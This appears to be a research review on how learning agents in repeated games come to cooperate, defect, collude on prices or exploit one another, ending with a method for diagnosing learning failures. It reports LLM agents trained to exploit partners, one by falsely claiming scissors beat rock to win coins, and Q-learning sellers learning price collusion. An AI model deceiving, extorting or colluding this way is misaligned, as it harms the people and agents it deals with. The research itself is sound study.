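The agents abandon defection because it earns less than they estimated, and this happens only if certain initial estimates are too high. In this example, the initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be between 10 and 19.5, and the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 19.5 and 30. If the first estimate were 9, the agents would never try cooperating, because permanent defection would always have a higher estimated value.

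Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents leave always-defect with high probability if they learn slowly and explore rarely. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one without exploration, because the agents may reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy of the second phase. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, no pair cooperated when the exploration rate was 0.2. Agents that used a small neural network instead of a table also reached Pavlov, after about 6,000 training steps, when they had first trained against a random opponent.

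The proof is limited to players that share one table and therefore switch actions in the same round. If A had its own table and switched to cooperation first, B would exploit it, and A's estimate for cooperating would fall before B switched. Without exploration, the two copies also make identical moves in every round, so they always earn the same payoff. The theorem therefore covers escape from mutual defection, but it doesn't show that an exploiter and its victim would learn to cooperate.

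### Two separate learners

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied agents that each had their own table and learned with an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. The payoffs were near 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2, and the agents valued future payoffs highly. When exploration was rare, it was stable for both agents to always defect, for both to play grim trigger, or for both to play Pavlov. The always-defect pair was stable at every setting.

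Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the randomness from learning by having the agents respond to average payoffs. At best, 40% to 50% of random starting tables then led to Pavlov. When the agents learned from actual, noisy rounds, the share rose to over 80%.

This is likely because noise pushes a pair out of the other two equilibria more easily than out of Pavlov. Grim trigger is especially fragile because one exploratory defection leaves both agents defecting until they happen to cooperate in the same round. Pavlov players need only two rounds to recover from the same defection.

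The shares of pairs playing always-defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share playing Pavlov kept climbing. Stopping the experiment near the peak would have shown far more defection than the agents eventually settled into. The agents took around a million rounds to reach high cooperation when they updated after each round, and around 100,000 when they learned from batches of several thousand rounds.

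Pavlov still gives little protection against an exploiter if learning stops. Against a permanent defector, a Pavlov player with a fixed table alternates between cooperating and defecting. It loses in the same way as Claude Sonnet 4's forgiving strategy, averaging 0.5 a round with the usual payoffs. If the player kept learning, its estimate of the value of cooperating would fall, and it could return to defection.

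### Reward, discount factor and memory

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, varied the incentives more systematically. An agent earned 50 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 25 when both defected (P) and 12 for cooperating with a defector (S). They set the reward for mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48, the discount factor at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, and the agents' memory at one, two or three rounds. For each combination, they trained 1,000 pairs of separate Q-learners until neither agent's strategy had changed for a billion rounds.

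Higher rewards and higher discount factors generally increased cooperation, though average cooperation never exceeded 60% for any combination. The agents never cooperated in the one case where grim trigger was not an equilibrium, and they often cooperated little even when it was. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.4, they cooperated in fewer than 3% of rounds. People playing the same game for money cooperated in about 60%.

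The length of the agents' memory mattered much less. At the main learning settings, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated about 3 percentage points less than those that remembered one, and those that remembered three cooperated about 7 points less than those that remembered one. Across all learning settings, longer memory slightly increased cooperation. Most of the strategies the agents learned used only the last round.

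The agents learned always-defect, tit-for-tat, Pavlov and a strategy that cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two agents using this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as Bertrand and colleagues' learners do in their second phase. At the highest reward, it was the most common strategy at the two highest discount factors, 0.9 and 0.95, which explains why cooperation was slightly lower at 0.95 than at 0.9. The agents almost never learned grim trigger, which people often play.

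This strategy is another learning failure. When the partner is about to cooperate, an agent could defect and earn 50 points instead of 48. Both would defect in the next round either way, so the agent would gain 2 points without losing any later.

More exploration helps separate such mistakes from cooperation that the agents have reason to keep. Kasberger and colleagues compare people with agents at two levels of exploration. At the lower level, an agent reaches each entry about 20 times by chance alone, and at the higher level about 1,000 times. The difference between the two comparisons is the effect of exploring more, which the table shows in percentage points of cooperation for agents that remember one round.

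| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.90 | −9 | −20 | +15 |
| 0.95 | −30 | +29 | +31 |

Agents that explored more cooperated less where cooperation was hard to sustain, so part of the cooperation at the lower exploration level came from poor learning. Where cooperation was easy to sustain, more exploration increased it, and Pavlov became more common. The stability condition for Pavlov explains some of this. At a reward of 32, Pavlov is not stable at any discount factor, and cooperation fell. At a reward of 40, Pavlov is stable at discount factors above 0.67, so the condition doesn't explain why cooperation also fell at 0.9.

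Kasberger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 play these games. It cooperated about 75% to 80% of the time, and neither the reward nor the discount factor made much difference. Although the Q-learners started with no knowledge of the game, their behaviour depended far more on these incentives than GPT-3.5's did.

### Do pricing algorithms punish each other?

Economists have examined the reasons for cooperation most closely in pricing, where high prices may indicate illegal collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning sellers each choose from 15 prices and remember the last period's prices, so each seller's table has 3,375 entries. In the main experiment, the sellers ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition.

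Sellers might keep prices high because they deter each other from undercutting, or because they have not discovered that a lower price would earn them more profit. To distinguish between these explanations, Calvano and colleagues checked the sellers' incentives in three ways.

Calvano and colleagues first removed the means or the motive to punish. Sellers with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. When the discount factor, the weight sellers place on future profits, was lowered to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16% of the monopoly gain, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for up to 12%. These results fit the idea that fear of punishment deters sellers from undercutting each other, but the extra profit rose slightly again below 0.35, which deterrence cannot explain.

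They then calculated each seller's best reply to the other's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best reply along the path they followed. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best reply was 0.2%. In situations the sellers rarely reached, the average loss was larger but still below 2%.

In the third test, Calvano and colleagues let the prices settle, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then returned control to its learned strategy. The other seller responded by cutting its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, not far above the competitive price of about 1.47. Both sellers then raised their prices gradually and usually reached the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

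After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. This is consistent with punishment, since a system drifting back to its resting point would not fall further first. The response was also far stronger than that of the language-model sellers described earlier, which responded to a cut of 0.10 by lowering their own prices by about 0.01.

This is good evidence that these sellers learned to deter each other, but it doesn't show that other algorithms with high prices have done the same. Calvano and colleagues point to a study by Waltman and Kaymak in which sellers without memory restricted output even more than sellers with it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that spontaneous coupling can keep prices high without reward or punishment. The number of available prices also matters. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had sellers take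 turns setting prices and found stable collusion when there were few prices to choose from, but increasingly uneven price cycles when there were many.

Critics question how much of the observed collusion is deliberate in any sense. Abada and Lambin argue that poor exploration can produce outcomes that only seem collusive, and their 2024 paper with Tchakarov is titled *Collusion by mistake*. On this view, sellers keep prices high because they stopped experimenting before they found a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues' results support part of the argument, since their sellers played best replies less often when they explored less. But the sellers that explored widely also kept prices high, and prices tended to be highest where punishment was harshest.

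In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues return to the question in response to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They attribute the difference between the two sets of results to how the algorithms explore, and argue that sellers that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

### Looking 20 periods ahead, training for 850,000

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in these findings. In a later version of the paper, they argue that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. They also object that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

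The discount factor is separate from the length of training. With a discount factor of 0.95, later payoffs together count as much as about 20 periods at full value, but an agent may need hundreds of thousands of periods before its estimates settle.

| Study | Discount factor | Periods that count | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltman and Kaymak, no memory | 0 | 1 | 500,000 rounds |
| Bertrand and colleagues, shared table | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2,000 rounds |
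| Barfuss and Meylahn, separate tables | 0.98 to 0.99 | 50 to 100 | About 100,000 to 1 million rounds |
| Calvano and colleagues, pricing | 0.95 | 20 | About 400,000 to several million periods |
| Kasberger and colleagues | 0.5 to 0.95 | 2 to 20 | Until no change for a billion rounds |

At one intermediate setting, Calvano and colleagues' sellers took 850,000 periods on average to train. That would be more than a year and a half if they changed prices once a minute, and over 2,300 years if they changed them once a day. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 values a profit 200 periods away at less than 0.01% of the same profit today, so it would have no reason to go through the training for the sake of the collusion at the end.

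The objection is weaker if the firm trains its algorithm in a simulation before using it, which is how Kasberger and colleagues interpret their experiment. Calvano and colleagues also report that prices begin to rise long before the strategies settle. Sellers may not need to start from scratch, either. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing software raised profit margins only where competing stations also used it. That finding is consistent with collusion, but it doesn't show which algorithms the stations used or whether they had learned to punish.

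Whether a study stopped too early also depends on the kind of agent. A language model can respond to a betrayal within ten rounds, but ten rounds change at most ten entries in a Q-learner's table. If a study had ended after 100,000 periods, Calvano and colleagues' sellers would still have been making at least 14% of their moves at random in a typical run with a middling exploration setting. Whether they cooperated or defected at that stage would be weak evidence of the strategies they would eventually learn.

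Changing the discount factor, δ, can alter how agents learn as well as their incentives. In the update rule, δ multiplies the estimate of later payoffs, so it also affects how heavily new experience counts against old. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this explains the small rise in profits at very low discount factors, and they found that Q-learning also performs poorly when δ is close to 1. More cooperation at a higher δ is therefore not necessarily a response to the longer future, and researchers also have to test the agents' final strategies, as in the forced price cut.

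After training, each seller's strategy earns almost as much as the best reply to the other seller would, so a cleverer rival could gain little by replacing either one. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a rival could exploit a seller that is still learning.

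## What happens when agents learn to influence how others learn?

A learner does more of whatever is rewarded, so a partner that controls which actions are rewarded can steer it. The partner can reward cooperation just enough to keep the learner cooperating, while taking most of the gain for itself. An agent that can steer usually ends up exploiting one that can't, but two agents that can steer each other sometimes end up cooperating.

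### A fixed rule that exploits any learner

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player can do this while remembering only the last round.

A player's surplus here is its average payoff minus the mutual-defection payoff. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, A can make its surplus three times B's by following the rule in the last column.

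| Last round | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus minus 3 × B's | A's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Only A cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0 |
| Only B cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the fourth-column entry divided by 13, plus 1 if A has just cooperated. The fourth column therefore sets how far A's chance of cooperating moves up or down after each outcome. Over a long match these movements must average zero, because A's cooperation rate cannot keep rising or falling. The fourth column must then average zero too, so A's surplus is three times B's, whatever strategy B uses.

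B can still decide how large both surpluses are. If B always defects, A soon does the same and both earn 1. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so A averages 3.73 and B 1.91. This is the highest average B can get while A's surplus is three times B's. A partner that adapts will therefore do best by cooperating fully, and each step toward full cooperation raises A's average three times as much as B's.

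By the definitions used so far, B has not failed to learn, because cooperating is its best reply to A's rule. A longer match only gives B more time to learn this. A can also demand a higher ratio, such as ten to one. B's best reply then earns B 1.31 and A 4.13, and A's payoff is close to the limit of about 4.3 that the folk theorem allows.

### Why extortion is hard to keep up

Extortioners do badly against each other. If A insists on three times B's surplus and B insists on three times A's, both demands can be met only when both surpluses are zero, so each earns 1. Because tit-for-tat keeps the two scores level over a long match, an extortioner facing it also earns 1, instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

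Refusing to comply also hurts the victim less than the extortioner. In the example, a partner that holds out gives up 0.91 points a round, while A loses 2.73. People are often willing to accept such a loss. In a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, people punished extortionate programs by not cooperating fully, and those programs earned less than generous ones.

In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, however, extortion earned more than generosity when the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had had time to learn, they cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortioners ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded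 with extra gain* reports that a bonus for being more competitive makes extortioners harder to discipline.

Holding out against an extortioner with a fixed rule only lowers both scores, but if the extortioner is also learning, the refusal can teach it to demand less. *Outlearning extortioners* finds that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

### Steering a learner that has no regrets

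Many learning algorithms have guarantees about their regret, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines as the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by the other player. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a player, the "optimizer", can secure almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The Stackelberg value is what the optimizer would earn in a single round if it could commit to a strategy first and the learner then chose its best reply.

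In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the no-regret guarantee protects the learner from exploitation. Defection is the dominant move, so a no-regret learner soon stops cooperating, and the optimizer can earn only about 1 a round. But regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so it ignores retaliation. Suppose the learner instead chooses one strategy for each long match, either always cooperating or always defecting, and A plays the three-to-one rule every time. The learner earns 1.91 a round by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so a no-regret learner comes to cooperate despite the extortion.

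A learner with three or more actions can do even worse. Deng and colleagues proved that in some games an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value against "mean-based" learners, which play whichever action has the best record so far. In the game below, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's. The Stackelberg value is 0.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
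|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimizer plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer plays Up for 1,000 rounds and Down for the next 1,000. The learner settles on Left in the first half. By then, Left would have earned 100 in total, Middle −1,000 and Right 0. Once the optimizer switches to Down, Left loses its lead within about 100 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the better reply, but its total is so low that it needs the whole second half to catch up. The optimizer therefore earns 2 a round for about 900 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the match.

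The learner finishes with no regret, because playing any single action in all 2,000 rounds would have earned it no more than 0. A stricter guarantee, "no swap regret", would have protected it. That standard also applies separately to the rounds in which the learner played Right, where playing Middle would have earned 1 a round. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value against a learner that meets this standard, or against any no-regret learner with only two actions.

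The trick also depends on when the game ends. If the optimizer kept playing Down after round 2,000, the learner would switch to Middle and the optimizer would lose 2 a round. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites work on repeated contracts in which uncertainty about how long the interaction will last can reduce the exploiter's advantage over a learner.

Their own results concern zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the guarantee rules out lasting gains per round, but an optimizer can still gain a total that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. They show that random errors in the learner's feedback do not generally remove this gain, although the optimizer may need to know more about how the learner responds. However, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the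 optimizer's best plan can be computationally hard.

### Training an agent to steer

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an algorithm that lets agents discover how to influence a learning partner. An extortioner, by contrast, follows a rule that a mathematician worked out. Choosing behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns is now called opponent shaping.

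Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters that determine how A and B play, and V_A and V_B their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ_A to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B), as if θ_B were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η × ∂V_B/∂θ_B.

Here Δθ_B is the update that B will make next if B is an ordinary learner with learning rate η. It depends on θ_A, so A can influence it. If each agent has one parameter, the slope that A follows is approximately

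∂V_A/∂θ_A + η × ∂V_A/∂θ_B × ∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B.

The first term is the ordinary one. The second multiplies what A would gain from a change in B's parameter by A's ability to cause that change.

A small example shows how this can reverse what A learns. Suppose A defects whenever B has just defected, and cooperates with probability *x* when B has just cooperated. B cooperates with probability *y* in every round. With the usual payoffs, their long-run averages are

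V_A = 1 + 4*y* − *xy* − *xy*² and V_B = 1 − *y* + 4*xy* − *xy*².

At *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.2, the ordinary slope for *x* is −0.24, so an ordinary learner would reciprocate less. The second term is about 11.9η, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the total slope rises to about 0.95, and a LOLA agent reciprocates more. This matters because when *y* is 0.2, B learns to cooperate more only if *x* is above about 0.28.

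Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. In each round, both agents received −1 if they both cooperated and −2 if they both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary learner earns | −1.99 | −1.54 |
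| A LOLA agent earns | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, as in the previous section, while two LOLA agents cooperated almost fully. Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases when paired with each other, and ordinary learners did so in 20.8%. The payoffs are safer evidence than these percentages. The 20.8% cannot mean that a fifth of the ordinary pairs cooperated, because their average payoff would then have been about −1.8.

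When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 more than it would have under mutual defection, and the ordinary learner earned 0.46 more. The ordinary learner also did better than it would have with another ordinary learner. An agent earned more by using LOLA whether its partner was an ordinary learner or a LOLA agent, so each agent has a reason to adopt it. An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA and looked one step further ahead earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 it would have earned with plain LOLA. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching more widely.

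The original method, LOLA, also needs the partner's parameters. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents that had these parameters took coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from the partner's behaviour, this fell to about 60%. *LOQA* (2024) instead influences the partner through the estimates of future reward, or Q-values, that guide its choices.

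### Why one shaper extorts and two may cooperate

LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a similar reason for LOLA's failure to settle in some games, and blends LOLA with a more stable method.

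It was therefore unclear why two LOLA agents cooperated. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation based on extortion. They first paired learning-aware agents, which take their partner's learning into account, with ordinary learners. The learning-aware agents learned to extort, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

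This is possible because the three-to-one rule leaves the partner a quarter of whatever the pair earns above mutual defection, and every cooperative move raises the pair's total. An agent facing an extortioner can therefore gain by cooperating more. If both agents are extortioners and both are learning, each pushes the other to cooperate more.

Learning-aware agents kept defecting when they trained only with one another. They cooperated when their training group also included ordinary learners, because extorting those learners gave them a reason to stop defecting unconditionally.

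Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA combines the same two pressures when it looks only a few updates ahead. The ordinary learner it simulates starts with the real partner's parameters and stays close to them, so the agent is in effect also training against another extortioner. If LOLA looks many updates ahead, the simulated learner moves away from the real partner and only the pressure to extort remains. In their tests, pairs that looked far ahead earned little because the two agents were trying to extort each other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze an agent that looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new ordinary learner against it, the new agent learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which it would not have done if the frozen agent had simply learned to defect.

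The horizon also matters here, measured in the partner's learning updates. One shaping agent trained over a sequence of matches, with its partner updating after each. It kept the partner's defection rate low at first, then exploited the partner towards the end of the sequence, when few updates were left to influence.

### Cooperation from varied partners

These methods either build in an assumption about how the partner learns or divide agents into fast learners and slow shapers. Weis and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation without either feature if agents train with a varied enough set of partners.

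The game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and every match lasted 100 rounds. Each learning agent was a small neural network that could use the entire history of the match. It played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple partners with fixed rules. Each simple partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for after each of the four possible outcomes. The learning agents had no direct information about which kind of partner they faced.

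Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes an agent more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a match, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves with better simulated results. With both algorithms, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten training runs.

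Two changes to the design each led to mutual defection instead. Weis and colleagues first removed the simple partners, and in a separate test kept them but told each agent whom it was facing, including the exact rule of any simple partner. An agent with this information doesn't need to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves, so another learner has less opportunity to influence it.

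There is a simpler explanation for the second result. An agent that cannot tell learners from simple partners may have to treat them alike at first, so any habit of testing a stranger's willingness to cooperate carries over. A label lets it learn separately that it should defect on other learners. The more direct evidence for extortion comes from three further experiments, which Weis and colleagues ran in sequence:

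1. They trained an agent only against the simple partners. It learned to identify a new partner's strategy during a match and move to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted within each match.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a match, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

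In the second experiment, only one side could shape the other. With PPI, the exploiter earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 that mutual cooperation yields but more than its victim earned. With A2C it earned about 1.25, so the victim averaged at most 0.5. The frozen agent could adapt to its partner within each match, but it could not learn across matches that adapting this way left it open to exploitation.

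The third experiment was less stable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five training runs they later returned to defection.

Even in the main experiment, the agents still exploited many partners that could not respond to their moves, though they cooperated with those that could. Partway through training, they defected heavily once they had identified a partner whose rule did not resemble tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than about half, and most random rules don't respond that strongly.

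### Shaping language models

Opponent shaping also works on language models whose weights change during play. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. One agent, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round match. The other, the shaper, updated only after five matches and was given a running count of the outcomes across all of them, so it could see how its partner was changing.

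In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary learners both ended up defecting and earned 1 each. When a shaper was paired with an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10. The result was similar when the partner started out much less cooperative. Giving an ordinary learner extra information, in the form of a count of the outcomes within each match, was not enough to produce the effect.

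This is worse for the victim than extortion. An extortioner can earn at most about 3.67 in this game because it must leave its partner at least as well off as under mutual defection. Here the partner earned 0.10 when it could have earned 1 by defecting, so it had failed to learn. It had probably settled so firmly on cooperating that it rarely tried defecting.

It is uncertain how long such a failure would last. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Training ended after 200 to 300 updates. With more training, the partner might have learned to defect, in which case the reported scores reflect only a temporary stage of learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues found similar scores in matches of other lengths, but they ran those matches after training, when the partner could no longer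 learn.

They also trained a shaper that brought its partner to mutual cooperation. It received 6 for mutual cooperation and only 4 for exploiting its partner, so it no longer faced a dilemma. The experiment shows that shaping can lead a self-interested learner to cooperate, but not that a self-interested shaper would choose to shape its partner this way.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a training method that makes agents cooperative without leaving them open to exploitation. They first confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning turns several families of language models greedy, even when the models begin by cooperating. They then adapted a method called advantage alignment. An "advantage" is the amount by which a move's results beat the average. The method gives each of an agent's moves the credit

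own advantage + βγ × partner's advantage × weighted sum of the agent's own past advantages,

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ discounts older rounds. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the added term reinforces moves that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it reinforces moves that hurt the partner. For example, take β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a single past advantage of −2 in the previous round. A move that costs the partner 3 then gains about 2.4 in extra credit. The method therefore rewards reciprocity directly.

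In ten-round matches with the usual payoffs, agents based on Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.96 points a round after this training and 1.0 without the added term. Mutual defection in the last round alone would have brought the average down to 2.8, so the agents seldom defected at the end, even though every match had the same length. Piche and colleagues also found no difference between training with fixed and random match lengths. Against a partner that always defected, their agents lost the first round and then defected too.

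In a harder game, Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins, which are worth more to one of them. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the new agent began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. When they trained another new agent in the same way against a frozen agent that had been trained with advantage alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate.

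The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished agent does not. The successful agents still exploited others to some extent. When paired with agents that had learned to maximise the two players' combined reward, they averaged 44.9 while their partners averaged 37.1.

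## How can a failure to learn be told apart from an effect of the horizon?

Nobody knows whether the Gemma agent that a shaper exploited would eventually have learned to defect, because its training stopped too soon. Learning failure, a horizon effect, early stopping and correct learning can all produce the same record of moves, but they lead to different results when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Researchers can usually tell them apart in seven steps, the first of which needs only arithmetic.

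### Step 1: calculate the best reply

An agent has failed to learn only if a better reply was available given what it knew. To check this, the experimenter needs the payoffs, the partner's rule (or a range of likely rules) and the exact wording of what the agent was told about when the game would end. If the end was hidden, the experimenter has to calculate the best reply for a range of beliefs about it. With the usual payoffs, for example, defection is the best reply to grim trigger for an agent that puts the chance of another round below 0.5. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of what the agent believed before treating defection in such a match as evidence of failure.

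A quicker check for victims is to compare an agent's average payoff with P, the payoff for mutual defection. An agent that averages well below P could have earned more by always defecting, whatever the horizon, so the horizon can't explain its low payoff. An agent that averages more than P may be replying well even if its partner earns far more. The partner of the three-to-one extortioner, for example, averaged 1.91 and could not have earned more.

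The check needs to allow for a small loss while an agent learns how its opponent plays. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat gives up one point because it cooperates once before it knows whom it is facing. The information gained justifies one loss of that size, but not the same loss in every third round of a long match.

### Step 2: change only what the agents know about the end

The next step is to run the same match with different information about its end, keeping the code, the payoffs, the stated goal and the actual number of rounds the same. Four versions are enough: a known end, a hidden end, a random end with a continuation probability well above the threshold for cooperation, and a random end with a probability well below it. If the horizon explains the defection, agents should cooperate more at the high probability than at the low one, and should defect near the end when they know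 which round is last. If they failed to learn or ran out of rounds, they should behave much the same in all four versions.

Both random-end versions are needed because some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, react to any mention of an ending but not to its probability. An experimenter who had compared only "no information" with "a 1% chance" would have wrongly reported a horizon effect.

Leaving the number of rounds unstated does not give a neutral baseline either. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had agents choose how much to produce in a market where extra output lowers everyone's price. When agents weren't told the number of rounds, they seemed to waver at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and the pattern depended heavily on the model. The paper's other two prompts are hard to compare because they differed in the goal as well as the horizon. One told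 agents to be short-sighted, and the other told them to maximise their total over all rounds.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has a better way to hide the end of the game than leaving the number of rounds out of the prompt. Its prompt tells each agent that neither it nor its counterpart knows when the final round will come, and that nobody will announce it in advance, so each agent also knows what its partner knows about the end.

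### Step 3: vary the length of the match

When agents know which round is last, an experimenter can compare matches of different lengths to see whether defection depends on the round number or on the number of rounds left. The table gives four patterns that might appear in matches of 10 and 20 rounds.

| In a 10-round match | In a 20-round match | What play depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Defection from round 9 | Defection from round 19 | The distance from the end, so a horizon effect |
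| Defection from round 6 | Defection from round 6 | The rounds already played, and not those to come |
| Defection throughout | Defection until round 14, then cooperation | Time to learn, so the shorter match stopped too soon |
| Defection throughout | Defection throughout | Undecided, since full backward induction and a fixed habit both fit |

Average cooperation over the whole match can be misleading. An agent that defects only in the last two rounds cooperates 80% of the time in a ten-round match and 90% of the time in a twenty-round match, although its rule is the same in both.

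Repeating the comparison with a hidden end is a useful control. A language model with fixed weights has no information about how far away a hidden end is. If the round in which it defects still shifts with the end, the prompts probably contain a clue, such as the wording of the last one. The control does not work for agents that have trained on many matches of equal length.

### Step 4: play against fixed opponents

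When two agents both adapt, neither has a fixed target, and either may be responsible for a poor result. Testing a learning agent against simple, fixed programs removes this problem. In a match with a high continuation probability, the best reply is to defect against a program that always defects or always cooperates, and to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

An agent that learns should come to play differently against opponents such as tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. An agent with a short horizon should defect against all of them, as should one that reasons about a single round at a time, so the test needs both a high and a low continuation probability to tell these two apart. An agent that cooperates with every opponent has a fixed disposition. One that cooperates with tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator, but not with the defector, is a reciprocator.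 It gives up points it could have taken from the unconditional cooperator, but it cannot be exploited for long.

A few opponents with different best replies are more informative here than a large field. Singh and colleagues used 240 strategies, which is a good way to measure a model's average performance, but the average does not show whether the model found the best reply to any one strategy.

Teo used a more direct method in his public goods game. He told each agent the others' average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, and recorded how much the agent then gave. For each extra token the others gave, the 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on how randomly it sampled its replies. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more. The smallest model he tested this way gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

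Teo concludes that the large model can respond to others but does not update during a match, because its contributions stay level or rise over ten rounds while people's fall. That does not quite follow, since his agents played in groups with the same settings. If four agents start at 10 tokens and then each give 5 plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round, they will stay at 10 for the whole match, even though each responds to the others in every round. Scripted partners whose contributions fell steadily would distinguish agents like these from agents that do not update, because a responsive agent would lower its own contributions too.

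### Step 5: replace or shorten the visible history

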